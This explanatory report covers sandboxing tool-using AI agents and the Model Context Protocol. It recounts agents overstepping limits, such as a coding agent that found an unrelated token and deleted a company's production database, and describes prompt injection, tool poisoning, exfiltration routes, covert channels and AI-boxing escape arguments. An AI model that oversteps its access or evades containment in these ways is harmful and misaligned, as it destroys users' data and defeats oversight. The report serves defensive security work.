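# Sandboxing AI Systems That Use Tools and the Model Context Protocol: Disposable Targets and Reviewed Network Access

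## What tool-using AI can reach and what a sandbox must stop

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file, contact a website or delete a database. It can do these things when developers connect it to software that acts on what it writes, and they usually call the combination an agent. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) borrow the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool can be any program the model can invoke, such as a command shell, a web search or a payment service.

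A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, processes, credentials and networks the code inside it can reach. Sandboxes existed long before AI agents, but agents have made them more pressing because a bad output can now trigger harmful actions. An attacker who manipulates a chatbot gets offensive text, as Mostafavi (2026) notes in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, but one who manipulates an agent may gain control of the machine it runs on.

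The running example is a developer who asks an agent to fix a web application whose customers cannot log in. The agent runs on the developer's laptop and has three tools: a shell, which executes any command; a package installer, which downloads published software libraries and adds them to the project; and an issue-tracker tool, which reads and writes the bug reports that the team and its users file.

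### The path of a tool call

The application, the program between the developer and the model, sends the model the developer's request and a description of each tool and the inputs it accepts. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that might name the shell tool and give a command to run the project's tests. The application checks the command, passes it to the shell to execute, and returns the output to the model as text. If the output shows three failing tests, the model may next request the contents of the file that handles logins. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the application stops it.

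Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model receives only the tool's description and result, not its code. The developer's application usually runs the tool. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic executes the call on its own servers, and several rounds may pass before the application receives anything. Whoever runs the tool is the one who can limit what it does.

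An application can execute every tool call unseen or show each one to the user first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began by showing each call, and its users approved about 93% of the prompts, paying less attention as the prompts piled up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a substitute in which file reads and edits within the project run without review, and a second model judges riskier calls before they run. In Anthropic's tests, this wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls and let through 17% of dangerous ones, though the second figure comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the automatic check became the default on most plans on August 14, 2026.

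Even a much better check would miss some harmful commands, because it happens before the command runs. "Run the tests" looks harmless, but it executes whatever code the test files contain. When the shell executes that code on the laptop, the operating system gives it the developer's permissions, so it can open whatever the developer can open and connect wherever the laptop can connect. The model can therefore reach whatever the program that carries out its calls can reach.

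A list of tools can be a poor guide to what an agent can reach. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser that holds the user's login, or code execution with an access token. Removing the Drive tool closes only one of these routes. A shell is the extreme case, since an agent can use it to do almost anything a computer can do.

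Pirch and colleagues compare a tool-using agent to an operating system. The model is like an untrusted user, its tools are like the system calls that ordinary programs use to request privileged operations, and the software that runs the agent is like the kernel, which grants or refuses those requests. The comparison is particularly useful because many agents carry their safety rules as written instructions to the model, which later text in the conversation can override, while a kernel enforces its rules whether or not the user has read them.

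### What the repair agent could reach

The table compares what the repair needs with what the three tools make available on an ordinary laptop with no sandbox.

| Tool | What the repair needs | What else is within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | The project's files and its tests | Other projects, private keys and saved cloud passwords; other programs running under the developer's account; the internet and the office network |
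| Package installer | A few known libraries | Any package on the public source, including installation scripts that run with the developer's rights |
| Issue-tracker tool | One bug report and one reply | Every project that the tool's access token covers, and text written by strangers |

Much of the right-hand column is there because developers keep keys and tokens on their machines for daily use. A token can often do more than its owner remembers.

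On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, was using the agent for a routine task when it hit a credential mismatch. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent searched for another token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it also gave authority over everything the company kept with its cloud provider, Railway. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held both the production database and the backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that rental customers' reservations disappeared and that some firms could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Crane later confirmed that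 the data had been recovered.

The agent's written "confession", which press coverage emphasized, is weak evidence of why it acted, as is any model's explanation after the fact. The rest of the account comes mostly from Crane. Still, how the incident happened is clear enough. A sandbox that hid the unrelated file would have kept the agent from getting the token. Blocking connections to Railway would also have prevented the incident, but it might have made the task impossible if the agent needed Railway to do it.

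### What a standard connector adds

In the example, the issue-tracker tool must connect to the application. Until late 2024, developers generally wrote that connection by hand for each pairing of application and service. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard to replace these custom integrations. For example, linking ten applications to twenty services could require two hundred separate connections. With a shared protocol, each application and each service implements it once, for a total of thirty implementations.

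Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles in MCP: host, client and server. The host is the application the user runs. It creates and contains the clients, each of which maintains a connection to exactly one server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data, either on the user's machine or remotely. When the repair agent looks up the bug report, the host's client sends the call to the issue-tracker server, which queries the tracker and returns the answer through the client to the host. The host then adds the answer to the model's context.

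The protocol has spread quickly. In its July 2026 release notes, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65%. Software development accounted for 90% of server downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since a downloaded tool may never be called, but the shift toward tools that make changes is clear.

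A standard connector widens an agent's reach in two ways. First, adding a service now takes a line of configuration instead of a programming project, so people add more services. Second, the model can carry data between services. Under MCP's design, a server should see neither the whole conversation nor the other servers, but the model's context contains results from all of them, and the model can copy what one server returned into a call to another. Three connected servers create six such one-way routes, and ten create ninety.

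MCP does not itself prevent this. The overview in its specification states that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and requires hosts to get the user's consent before invoking one, but it also states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. The host and the operating system have to enforce them, and it is easy to leave a gap. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the sandbox around shell commands does not cover MCP servers. A developer who turned it on for the repair agent would have confined the shell but left the issue-tracker server running outside the sandbox, unless the whole application was sandboxed too.

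### Four sources of harm

The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which a model takes text in a web page, file or tool result as instructions. Anyone able to file a bug report can add a line telling the agent to send the project's configuration file to an outside address, and the model receives that line in the same stream of text as the developer's request. Training helps a good deal. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* cites a benchmark in which single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the figure rose to 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over a hundred attempts. The instructions may also arrive through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. One of the prompt's routine-looking steps sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside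 address, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs.

Tools themselves can be malicious or faulty. A malicious package can do harm as soon as the model installs it, because its installation script can run immediately. Pirch and colleagues note that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Faulty tools can do as much damage as malicious ones. Railway's interface, for example, deleted PocketOS's volume without requesting confirmation. Operators of remote tools can also change the tools after a user has approved them.

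A third source is a mistake by the people who set up a test. They may believe that the application is connected to a practice database when its settings point to the live one. The model may then follow its instructions exactly, but on the wrong system. The mistake can also be in the network configuration. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that a misconfiguration had left models with internet access that their instructions said they lacked.

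Finally, a model may pursue its task beyond its instructions. Most of the examples from Anthropic's incident log are mundane. When a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused lines of development in a code repository, it tried to delete the shared copies as well as the local ones. Another agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic distinguishes overeagerness and misunderstanding from a model pursuing a goal of its own, which it said in March 2026 it did not see in practice. This distinction matters for training but much less for containment, because the same command does the same damage whatever the cause.

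The main advantage of a sandbox is that it restricts a program regardless of why the program misbehaves, so it limits a prompt-injected agent, a hostile package and an overeager agent alike. After the exercise with the pasted prompt, Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have protected the credentials, by blocking the outgoing transfer and keeping the credential files out of the agent's reach.

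A sandbox protects only partly against malicious tools. It can limit a package that runs inside it, but a remote MCP server runs on someone else's computer, so the sandbox can control only what the agent sends there. A sandbox may give no protection against setup mistakes, since the sandbox itself can be misconfigured. The remedy is to test its boundary from the inside before the run begins.

### Four things to isolate

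The repair agent needs to read and change files in the project directory, but not on the rest of the disk. Isolating processes means controlling which running programs the agent's code can see, stop or alter, and applying the same limits to any program it starts. The limits on started programs are easy to overlook. A test suite may launch a web server, which launches a database, and a restriction on only the first command would leave both unrestricted. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox for Claude Code, stressed that the sandbox's limits covered every script and subprocess that a command spawned.

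Credentials need separate treatment from the other contents of the files and program settings where they are usually stored, because they carry authority over systems elsewhere. If a password is copied out, whoever holds it can use it long after the sandbox is gone. The safest course is to keep the real credential outside the sandbox. Anthropic does this for the cloud version of Claude Code. The sandbox holds a limited substitute, and a service outside it checks each request to the code repository before attaching the real token. For example, the service checks that the agent is pushing only to the agreed branch.

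Network isolation limits which addresses the code can contact. Traffic leaving a sandbox is called egress, and developers commonly control it with an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks all others. Anthropic's engineers point out that file and network limits depend on each other. If network access is unrestricted, an agent can send out any secret it can read. An agent with unrestricted access to the disk can also tamper with the files that keep it confined.

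For the repair agent, a reasonable sandbox would contain a copy of the project, a practice database with invented customers and network access to a few approved packages. If the agent goes wrong and deletes that database, the developer can discard the sandbox and start another, losing perhaps an hour. Outside the sandbox, nobody can take back a leaked key or customer data that has already been sent, and a deleted live database can be restored only if someone kept a backup elsewhere.

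The developer decides, sometimes without noticing, where the line between inside and outside the sandbox falls. If the sandbox has write access to the only copy of the project, damage inside it is real damage. The issue-tracker tool also lets data out of the sandbox. An agent under a stranger's influence could use this connection, which the developer approved, to paste a secret from the project into a public reply. The repair must also leave the sandbox eventually. Once the developer merges the new login code and puts it into service, it runs with the live application's access to real customers, and the sandbox no longer restricts what it can do.

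## Isolation techniques and early plans for containing AI, 1973 to 2023

In the early 1970s, many customers shared the same computer, and one might want to run another's untrusted program on confidential data, such as a tax calculator on a company payroll. Operating systems could already stop a borrowed program from opening files it had no right to open. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, examined the remaining problem of how the customer could be sure that the program would not pass the payroll to the program's owner. The customer could see a bad calculation in the program's wrong answers, but a leak would generally leave no sign.

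### What it means to leak nothing

Lampson defines a confined program as one that cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. Confinement must prevent all such leaks, even if it breaks some programs that work when unconfined.

Some of the leaks he listed are obvious. The program could write the data to a file in its owner's directory or send the owner's program a message. Other leaks use things people don't usually think of as communication. For example, the program could encode a few bits of the data in the bill for its services, which its owner has to see.

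The borrowed program could also use file locks to send data to its owner without either program writing to a file. Suppose the operating system refuses to open a file that another program already has open. The borrowed program opens a file to signal a 1 and leaves it closed to signal a 0, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file. The programs use two more files in the same way to signal when each is ready for the next bit.

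Even without shared files, the borrowed program can leak information by alternating between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, while a program running alongside it measures the effect on the machine's speed. The signal is noisy, but the sender can encode it to arrive reliably, though slowly. Lampson called this a covert channel, a path that nobody intended for transferring information. Later writers also use the term for tricks like the file lock, which he classed as storage.

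Lampson proposed a rule he called transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. A simpler remedy would be to forbid a confined program to call any other program, but he thought this quite impractical because even reading a file or taking a turn on the processor involves the operating system. A developer who sandboxes the repair agent's shell but leaves the issue-tracker server outside breaks the transitivity rule. The agent then has transitive access, which means it can use a permitted service to reach systems that the sandbox cannot contact directly.

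For bills and covert channels, the customer has to decide in advance what goes into them. The two sides can agree on the bill beforehand, as in a purchase order, and the operating system can make the program follow an agreed pattern of activity by slowing it down or adding meaningless disk accesses. Lampson conceded that this might take a lot of resources and suggested a less demanding option, limiting how much a covert channel can carry. This protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit per second, a one-gigabyte customer database would take more than 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than five minutes.

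### Least privilege

Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out design principles that security engineers still use. The best known is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. For the repair agent, that means write access to one project folder and a tracker token that can read one bug report and post one reply. The token used to destroy PocketOS's database had too many privileges, since its owner wanted it only for managing web domains.

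Least privilege limits what a program can access but does not stop it from leaking the data it legitimately holds. Preventing such leaks also requires confinement, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release them. They also advise designers to minimise the machinery that several users share and all depend on, because each shared part is a possible path from one user to another and a flaw in it affects everybody.

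Developers of today's agents often don't follow this advice. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and found that all four check file access and process incoming text at the same privilege level. An attacker who takes over the part that processes incoming text therefore also controls the file access checks.

### What stands between the code and the host

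Isolation techniques differ mainly in what they put between a program's system calls and the host's kernel, which runs with full privileges. Luis Cardoso's *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* (2026) is the most useful recent comparison and the source of the performance and interface figures below.

The lightest technique leaves the program where it is and has the operating system block some of its requests. On Linux, a filter called seccomp can block chosen system calls, and Landlock can restrict a program to certain folders. A program cannot lift its Landlock restrictions, and any program it starts inherits them. macOS and Windows have equivalents. These restrictions need no administrator rights and take effect immediately, which makes them attractive on a laptop. Writing the rules is fiddly, though, because even a simple program depends on system libraries, security certificates and temporary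 folders, and it fails in confusing ways if the rules omit one.

A container is an isolated group of processes that still shares the host's kernel. Linux gives the group its own view of files, processes and network connections, limits its use of memory and processor time, and filters its system calls. Containers start quickly and many fit on one machine, and they became the standard way to ship server software in the 2010s. Docker, the best-known container system, permits hundreds of system calls by default, and a flaw in the kernel code behind any one of them can expose the host. Cardoso cites flaws of this kind from 2016 and 2022. Operators also undo the isolation, for instance by turning on a privileged mode that removes most of the restrictions. Cardoso considers containers insufficient for hostile code, however well hardened.

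Google's gVisor, released in 2018, puts a second kernel between untrusted code and the real kernel. This second kernel is an ordinary program that runs in user space, without kernel privileges, and it handles most of the untrusted code's system calls itself. In one published configuration, it needs only 68 kinds of call to the real kernel, or 53 without networking. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some programs do not run at all, because gVisor reimplements most of Linux but not every detail. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) describes a three-agent demonstration in which two gVisor developers had to give one group of containers fixed network addresses because the usual way of looking up names did not work.

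A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's virtualization features separate this guest kernel from the host, and untrusted code attacks the guest first. The host still has to provide virtual disks and network cards, so microVM makers offer as few of these as they can. Amazon's Firecracker, also from 2018, restricts the program that runs each virtual machine to 24 system calls and 30 device-control operations. The virtual machine boots in about 125 milliseconds, although preparing the network and storage can add to that. Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside a small virtual machine, so operators can keep their existing tools. Containers that Kata puts in the same virtual machine still share a kernel.

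WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that runs inside another program, the runtime. WebAssembly code cannot make system calls. It can use only the functions that the host program provides, so a module given one folder cannot request access to another. Modules start in microseconds to milliseconds. The whole repair agent could not run this way because it needs a shell and a package manager, but a single code-formatting tool could. A careless developer can defeat this isolation by providing a single function that runs any command.

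Dedicated hardware gives the untrusted code a machine that is used for nothing else, so the code shares neither a kernel nor a processor with other work. Physical separation, or air-gapping, also removes the network connection. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, doubted that air-gapping would provide complete isolation in practice. Developers may create unintended connections to get around a technical problem, and a program can vary its computation to alter the machine's radio emissions.

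| Technique | What stays exposed | Main cost | What it does nothing about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The host's kernel | Rules to write and maintain for each program | Kernel flaws; misuse of whatever the rules permit |
| Container | The host's kernel | Little speed lost, but easy to misconfigure | Kernel flaws; secrets in folders shared with it |
| gVisor | The user-space kernel and the few host calls it makes | Slower system calls and file access; some software fails | Data sent over permitted connections |
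| WebAssembly | The runtime and the functions the host provides | No shell, package manager or ordinary Linux programs | Runaway computation, unless the host sets limits |
| MicroVM | The host's virtualization code and the virtual devices | Memory and start-up time for a second kernel, which also needs patching | Credentials placed inside; data sent over permitted connections |
| Dedicated machine | Firmware and any network it joins | Buying hardware and resetting it between tests | Attacks on other machines on the same network |
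| Physical separation | Removable media, radio emissions and the staff | Moving software and results by hand | Tampering with the test's own records |

Graphics processors complicate most of these choices. Their drivers are large and need low-level access to the hardware, so giving a sandbox direct access to a graphics processor exposes much privileged code. Agents often do not need this access in the sandbox, because the model can run on one machine and its tool calls on another.

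### A perfect wall with an open network

Suppose the developer puts the repair agent's shell in a flawless microVM, on a machine that runs nothing else. The microVM holds a copy of the project, including a configuration file with the password for the live customer database. Its network is open so that the package installer can work.

A stranger uses a prompt injection in a bug report to request that file. The agent reads it, as its permissions allow, and sends the contents in an ordinary web request. The guest kernel passes the request to the virtual network card, and the host forwards it. All this happens without an escape from the virtual machine, and every component works as designed. The stranger now has the password to the live database and can log in from anywhere if the database accepts outside connections.

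A malicious package could do the same from its installation script, without any mistake by the model. An agent can also send data out without an attacker. In Perot and Chen's demonstration, the user asked an agent inside gVisor for a screenshot of a website. The agent's chat window could not display the picture, so the agent uploaded it to a public image-hosting service and replied with the link. The upload did no harm because the picture showed gVisor's public website. Uploading a screenshot of customer records would have been a data breach, and gVisor would not have stopped it.

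Cardoso calls this kind of failure policy leakage and treats the strength of the isolation and the list of things the code may touch as separate decisions. Strict access rules can also fail when the isolation is weak. A container with no network access still shares its host's kernel, so hostile code that exploits a kernel flaw can take over the host and use its connection. The repair agent needs reasonably strong isolation, a short list of permitted destinations, and a configuration file with no live password in it. It could still reach the issue tracker, which in Lampson's terms is a legitimate channel, like the bill. The agent needs some channel of this kind to report its work.

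### The debate over boxing

Writers on advanced AI raised the same problem when they asked whether people could keep a machine more intelligent than themselves in a "box", a sealed computer whose only connection to the world was a text conversation with its makers. The objection was that the machine would persuade its makers to let it out.

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, tested the objection in two role-played conversations. In each, he played the AI, and a volunteer who thought boxing would work played the gatekeeper. They typed to each other for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first test and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end. Both gatekeepers let him out, and Babcock and colleagues report that others later repeated the result.

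These results are thin evidence about AI. Yudkowsky called them "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers. The rules he wrote up afterwards also gave one person sole power over the release and barred that person from consulting a friend, and a laboratory need not adopt either restriction. The tests do undermine the claim that a person can always refuse to release the AI. In one respect the rules were too hard on the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper did not count as a win, even if the gatekeeper granted an "input-only" internet connection, which Yudkowsky listed among the things a real AI could obviously use to escape. Such a connection can also send data out, because a program that requests a web page chooses the address and can write data into it.

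Later writers were mostly pessimistic. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier paper's statement that researchers generally thought confinement was impossible to maintain. It also cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who held that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless" because people must observe an AI to get anything from it, and whatever they observe has already leaked.

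Alfonseca and colleagues, whose proof the same survey discusses, showed that no checker can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. They start with any harmless program and build a second one that runs the first to the end and then does something harmful. The second program causes harm exactly when the first one finishes. If the checker existed, it could therefore tell whether any harmless program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that in general.

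The proof is sound but, as the survey notes, it covers only arbitrary programs, and a sandbox does not usually need such a checker. For example, a firewall can block every connection without identifying the harmful ones. The proof matters more for the output of a contained AI. If the repair agent returns new login code, the developer has to rely on tests, review and limits on what the live application can do, because no general method can determine whether every possible piece of code is harmless.

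### What the containment papers required

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy moved the discussion toward ordinary computer security. They wanted a container in which researchers could safely test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human ability across most tasks. They agreed with the pessimists that containment is not a long-term solution, but thought it would give researchers time to test and correct a system until it no longer needed containing.

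Their example is an AGI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and whose only goal is a high score. It finds bugs that human players have also found, including one that allows a player to run arbitrary code and set the score to the largest number the game can store. If the program that reports the score can handle larger numbers, exploiting a flaw in the software running the game might raise the score further. By then the AGI is running code on a real server. It has crossed two boundaries that its developers thought were fixed, and it has done so to raise its score, not to escape. A test of whether a system is safe to test may therefore be unsafe itself.

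The 2016 paper gave six requirements for a container:

- It should block every input and output that the developers did not intend, including radio signals, deleted files left on a disk, and anything stored from one test to the next.
- The AGI should have no direct control over logs or debugging information, so that researchers see what it actually did.
- Automatic checks, or tripwires, should shut the system down if something looks wrong, and the AGI should be unable to remove them or study them in detail.
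- Researchers should be able to repeat a run exactly, with extra instruments attached.
- After a test, the hardware should return to a clean state, which rules out letting the AGI rewrite firmware.
- Experiments running side by side should have no way to communicate.

An air gap meets only part of the first requirement. An AGI on a disconnected machine could still falsify its own test results or leave something in the firmware for the next experiment. The requirement is broader than Lampson's aim, because the container must keep the evidence reliable as well as stop secrets from getting out.

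No software of the time met all six. In a follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of security flaws and found critical ones from the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualization product they looked at. They expected more flaws to appear, so they proposed stacking several dissimilar mechanisms so that one flaw would not defeat them all. They also proposed putting intrusion detection in the outer layers to detect an AGI that broke through the first layer. The layers have to be different because a single kernel flaw can defeat two layers that rely on the same kernel.

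They also proposed limiting what an AGI could learn by withholding books on psychology and negotiation, as well as the manuals for its own hardware and software. This part of the plan is outdated, because developers have since trained language models on vast amounts of text that cover all of these subjects.

### The gatekeeper and the need for a useful system

Babcock and colleagues expected people to be a weak point for several reasons besides persuasion. An employee might release an AGI deliberately out of conviction, staff might switch off a tripwire after too many false alarms, or someone might plug in a cable without understanding the significance. They saw one advantage over ordinary corporate security, since only a few people need to deal with an AGI directly and a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. Even so, they concluded that beyond some level of intelligence nobody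 should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted AGI, and that beyond a higher level people should handle even its log files with great care.

Experience with coding agents suggests that human approval fails as a safeguard before an AI needs to persuade anyone. Claude Code's users approved nearly everything it asked to do.

One way to protect a gatekeeper is to let the AI say very little, for example only answers to a handful of yes-or-no questions. Babcock and colleagues called measures this burdensome "heavy containment" and accepted that researchers would mostly refuse them. A system this limited is hard to develop and of little use, and a laboratory that imposed such limits would fall behind one that did not. Medium containment, such as specialised hardware, is noticeably inconvenient but bearable. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library, and the 2017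 guidelines put virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes in this class. Babcock and colleagues thought light measures were unlikely to hold a superintelligent system but worth having for weaker ones. They also worried that a container might be usable only up to a point, after which a frustrated researcher would disable something important to get the work done.

Owners may also let an AI out of a container that works perfectly. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argued that companies would give AI systems freedom to act because it was profitable and because their competitors were doing so. He pointed to automated trading, where firms kept trusting software with enormous sums even after a glitch cost one of them, Knight Capital, $440 million in 2012. Owners might also release a system because they believed, rightly or wrongly, that it was safe, or they might keep it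 confined but follow its advice so routinely that it effectively made the decisions.

I find this argument against relying on containment more persuasive than the argument that an AI could talk people into releasing it, and events have supported it more.

Sotala noted in 2016 that AI researchers used no confinement safeguards, which was reasonable given how limited their systems were, and that many of those systems were connected directly to the internet. In 2023 AutoGPT, one of the first widely discussed agents, gave a language model tools to pursue a user's goals on its own, and its developers designed it from the start to act without confinement.

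## MCP's first years: connectors that ran with the user's rights

Like AutoGPT, MCP leaves sandboxing to whoever installs it. When developers add an MCP server to an agent on a laptop, they often start a program that a stranger wrote and that runs with the developer's own rights. The model then reads whatever text the program returns. In 2025, the year after Anthropic released the protocol, security researchers began publishing attacks on both weaknesses.

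### From connection to result

Under the November 2025 version of the protocol, the repair agent's session with its issue-tracker server has five steps:

1. The client inside the developer's application starts the server or contacts it over the network.
2. The two programs exchange capabilities. The client sends the protocol version it uses and the optional features it supports, the server replies with its own, and the client confirms. A remote server can also issue a session ID, which the client attaches to every later request.
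3. The client requests the list of tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs. The host adds these to the model's context.
4. The model chooses a tool, and the client sends the server its name and inputs, for example "read issue" and the number 418.
5. The server returns the bug report or, if the call fails, an error message that the model can use to correct it.

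The latest revision on the protocol's official site, dated July 28, 2026, removes the second step. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a client can first send an optional discovery request to find out what the server supports. To keep information between calls, a server returns an identifier, which the model passes back with the next call. The change mainly helps with scale, because any copy of a busy server can now answer any request.

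Under the revision, outside text still enters the model's context through tool descriptions and tool results. The model receives the descriptions before it calls any tool, so a malicious server can influence the model without any of the server's tools running. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify the names clients and servers give for themselves, and advises against using those names for security decisions.

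### Local and remote servers

A local server is a program on the user's machine. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes how the client launches the server and exchanges messages with it through the standard input and output streams that the operating system gives every program. Unless someone sandboxes the server, it has the user's full access to files and networks, as the repair agent's shell does. Under the specification, local servers should take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program inherits when it starts, which can include keys for unrelated services.

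A local server can also outlast the task it was started for. The July 2026 revision advises clients not to tie the server process to one conversation, so a single process may serve several. Servers are supposed to treat each request independently, but a malicious or faulty server could carry data from one task into the next. A developer who wants a clean start for every repair therefore has to restart the server and replace the sandbox.

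A remote server runs on someone else's computer and can serve many clients at once. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) specifies that clients send it each message as a separate web request. By default, a remote server cannot open files on the laptop. It has only what the client sends and any access the user has granted it to the service behind it. For example, a remote issue-tracker server could not read the developer's private keys from the disk, but it could reach every project its token covers, and a manipulated agent might send it the keys.

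The user also has less control over changes to a remote server. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that a remote server's operator can alter the tool descriptions at any moment, while a local server changes only when the user installs an update. The user can then inspect the change, although Schneider adds that few people do.

Some local servers accept web requests instead of using the standard streams. A malicious website open in the user's browser may be able to contact such a server, which would treat the requests as if they came from the user's own machine. The specification therefore requires servers to check which site a request came from, and recommends that local servers accept connections only from the same machine.

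### Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

Tool poisoning means putting instructions for the model into a tool's description. For example, a currency converter's description might contain an instruction to read a private file first and include its contents in the request. *MCPXKIT* (2025) credits the security company Invariant Labs with first describing the attack and two variants of it in 2025. In one variant, the server changes its tools after the user has approved them. In the other, one server's descriptions alter how the model uses a different server.

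Invariant Labs demonstrated all of this with an MCP server for WhatsApp, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) recounts in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). The researchers connected a malicious server to the same client as a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool description looked harmless at installation but switched to malicious instructions after the second use. The model followed them and exposed the user's messages through the trusted server. The attack did not require a flaw in the WhatsApp server, which was answering requests from a client it had reason to trust.

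Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's list of tools to change over time and recommends, but does not require, that the server notify clients of changes. Legitimate servers need this freedom to add features. The weakness is that approval often covers the server in general, not the particular tool descriptions the user saw. The NSA notes that an approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without further review.

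### What the benchmarks measured

*MCPTox* (2025) tested tool poisoning against agents built on prominent language models, using tools from real MCP servers. The most vulnerable agent carried out the hidden instruction in just over 72% of cases, and every agent refused fewer than 3%. The most vulnerable agent therefore neither carried out nor refused about a quarter of the attacks, perhaps because the model overlooked the instruction or bungled it. So a low attack success rate does not prove that a model recognises attacks.

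These models are now more than a year old. The later figures for Claude Opus 4.7 are much lower, which suggests considerable progress, but they come from a different benchmark and a different company's own tests.

The application around the model also matters a great deal. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested four tool-poisoning attacks on seven MCP clients. The success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor, a coding application. Four attacks are too few for a precise ranking, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The study attributes the gap mainly to how the clients decide what to trust and how they validate it.

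Maloyan and Namiot's *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) ran attack scenarios from three existing benchmarks through MCP and reported success rates 7 to 15 percentage points higher than without it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, the rate was 38.7%, compared with a published figure of under 25% for the best agent. The evidence is weakened because the paper's table compares exact MCP results with ranges and upper limits from earlier work, so readers cannot use it to verify the 7-to-15-point increase. It is still plausible that MCP makes attacks easier, since its tool descriptions are another place to hide instructions.

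*MCPSecBench* (2025) goes beyond tool poisoning to cover attacks on the client, the server, the host and the communication between them. It counts an attack as successful if it causes a violation of the specification. This makes it useful for finding faulty implementations, but a violation may be harmless, and an agent can do serious damage without violating the specification.

### Servers that lend out their authority

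A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. MCP servers are prone to this because they commonly hold tokens for other services. Schneider notes that the protocol does not inherently identify the user behind a request, so a server with broad rights may use them for someone who has none.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a less obvious version, in servers that pass requests to another company's service. The user approves the MCP server once, and the service remembers the approval. If the MCP server does not keep its own record of which client application the user approved, an attacker can register a new client that benefits from the old approval. The guidance requires such servers to keep a list of approved clients for each user and to get consent for a new client before contacting the service.

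A related fault is token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token that another service issued and forwards it unchanged. The receiving service may then trust a request that nobody has properly checked and log it under the wrong party. The specification forbids servers from accepting tokens that were not issued for them.

Even with correct tokens, a server can have more authority than the task needs. The NSA describes how the GitHub MCP server could act for the user across private and public repositories, so a compromised tool could read private code and publish it in a public repository. The PocketOS case involved the same excess of privilege, but here the user had deliberately granted the access, for a tool that needed some of it.

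### Ordinary software flaws

Many reported weaknesses have little to do with language models. For example, the MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers under development, acted on messages without verifying them. An attacker could use this flaw, disclosed in 2025 as CVE-2025-49596, to run commands on the developer's machine. The NSA reports that version 0.14.1 fixed it.

In a second case, five organisations independently made the same mistake. Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency DINUM and an Indonesian city all fixed a request-forgery flaw in their MCP servers, according to the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the fixes on October 6. Request forgery is another form of transitive access, in which an outsider gets a server to contact an address that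 the outsider could not reach directly, such as an internal system. The usual remedy is to make the server refuse internal addresses, including those reached through a redirect.

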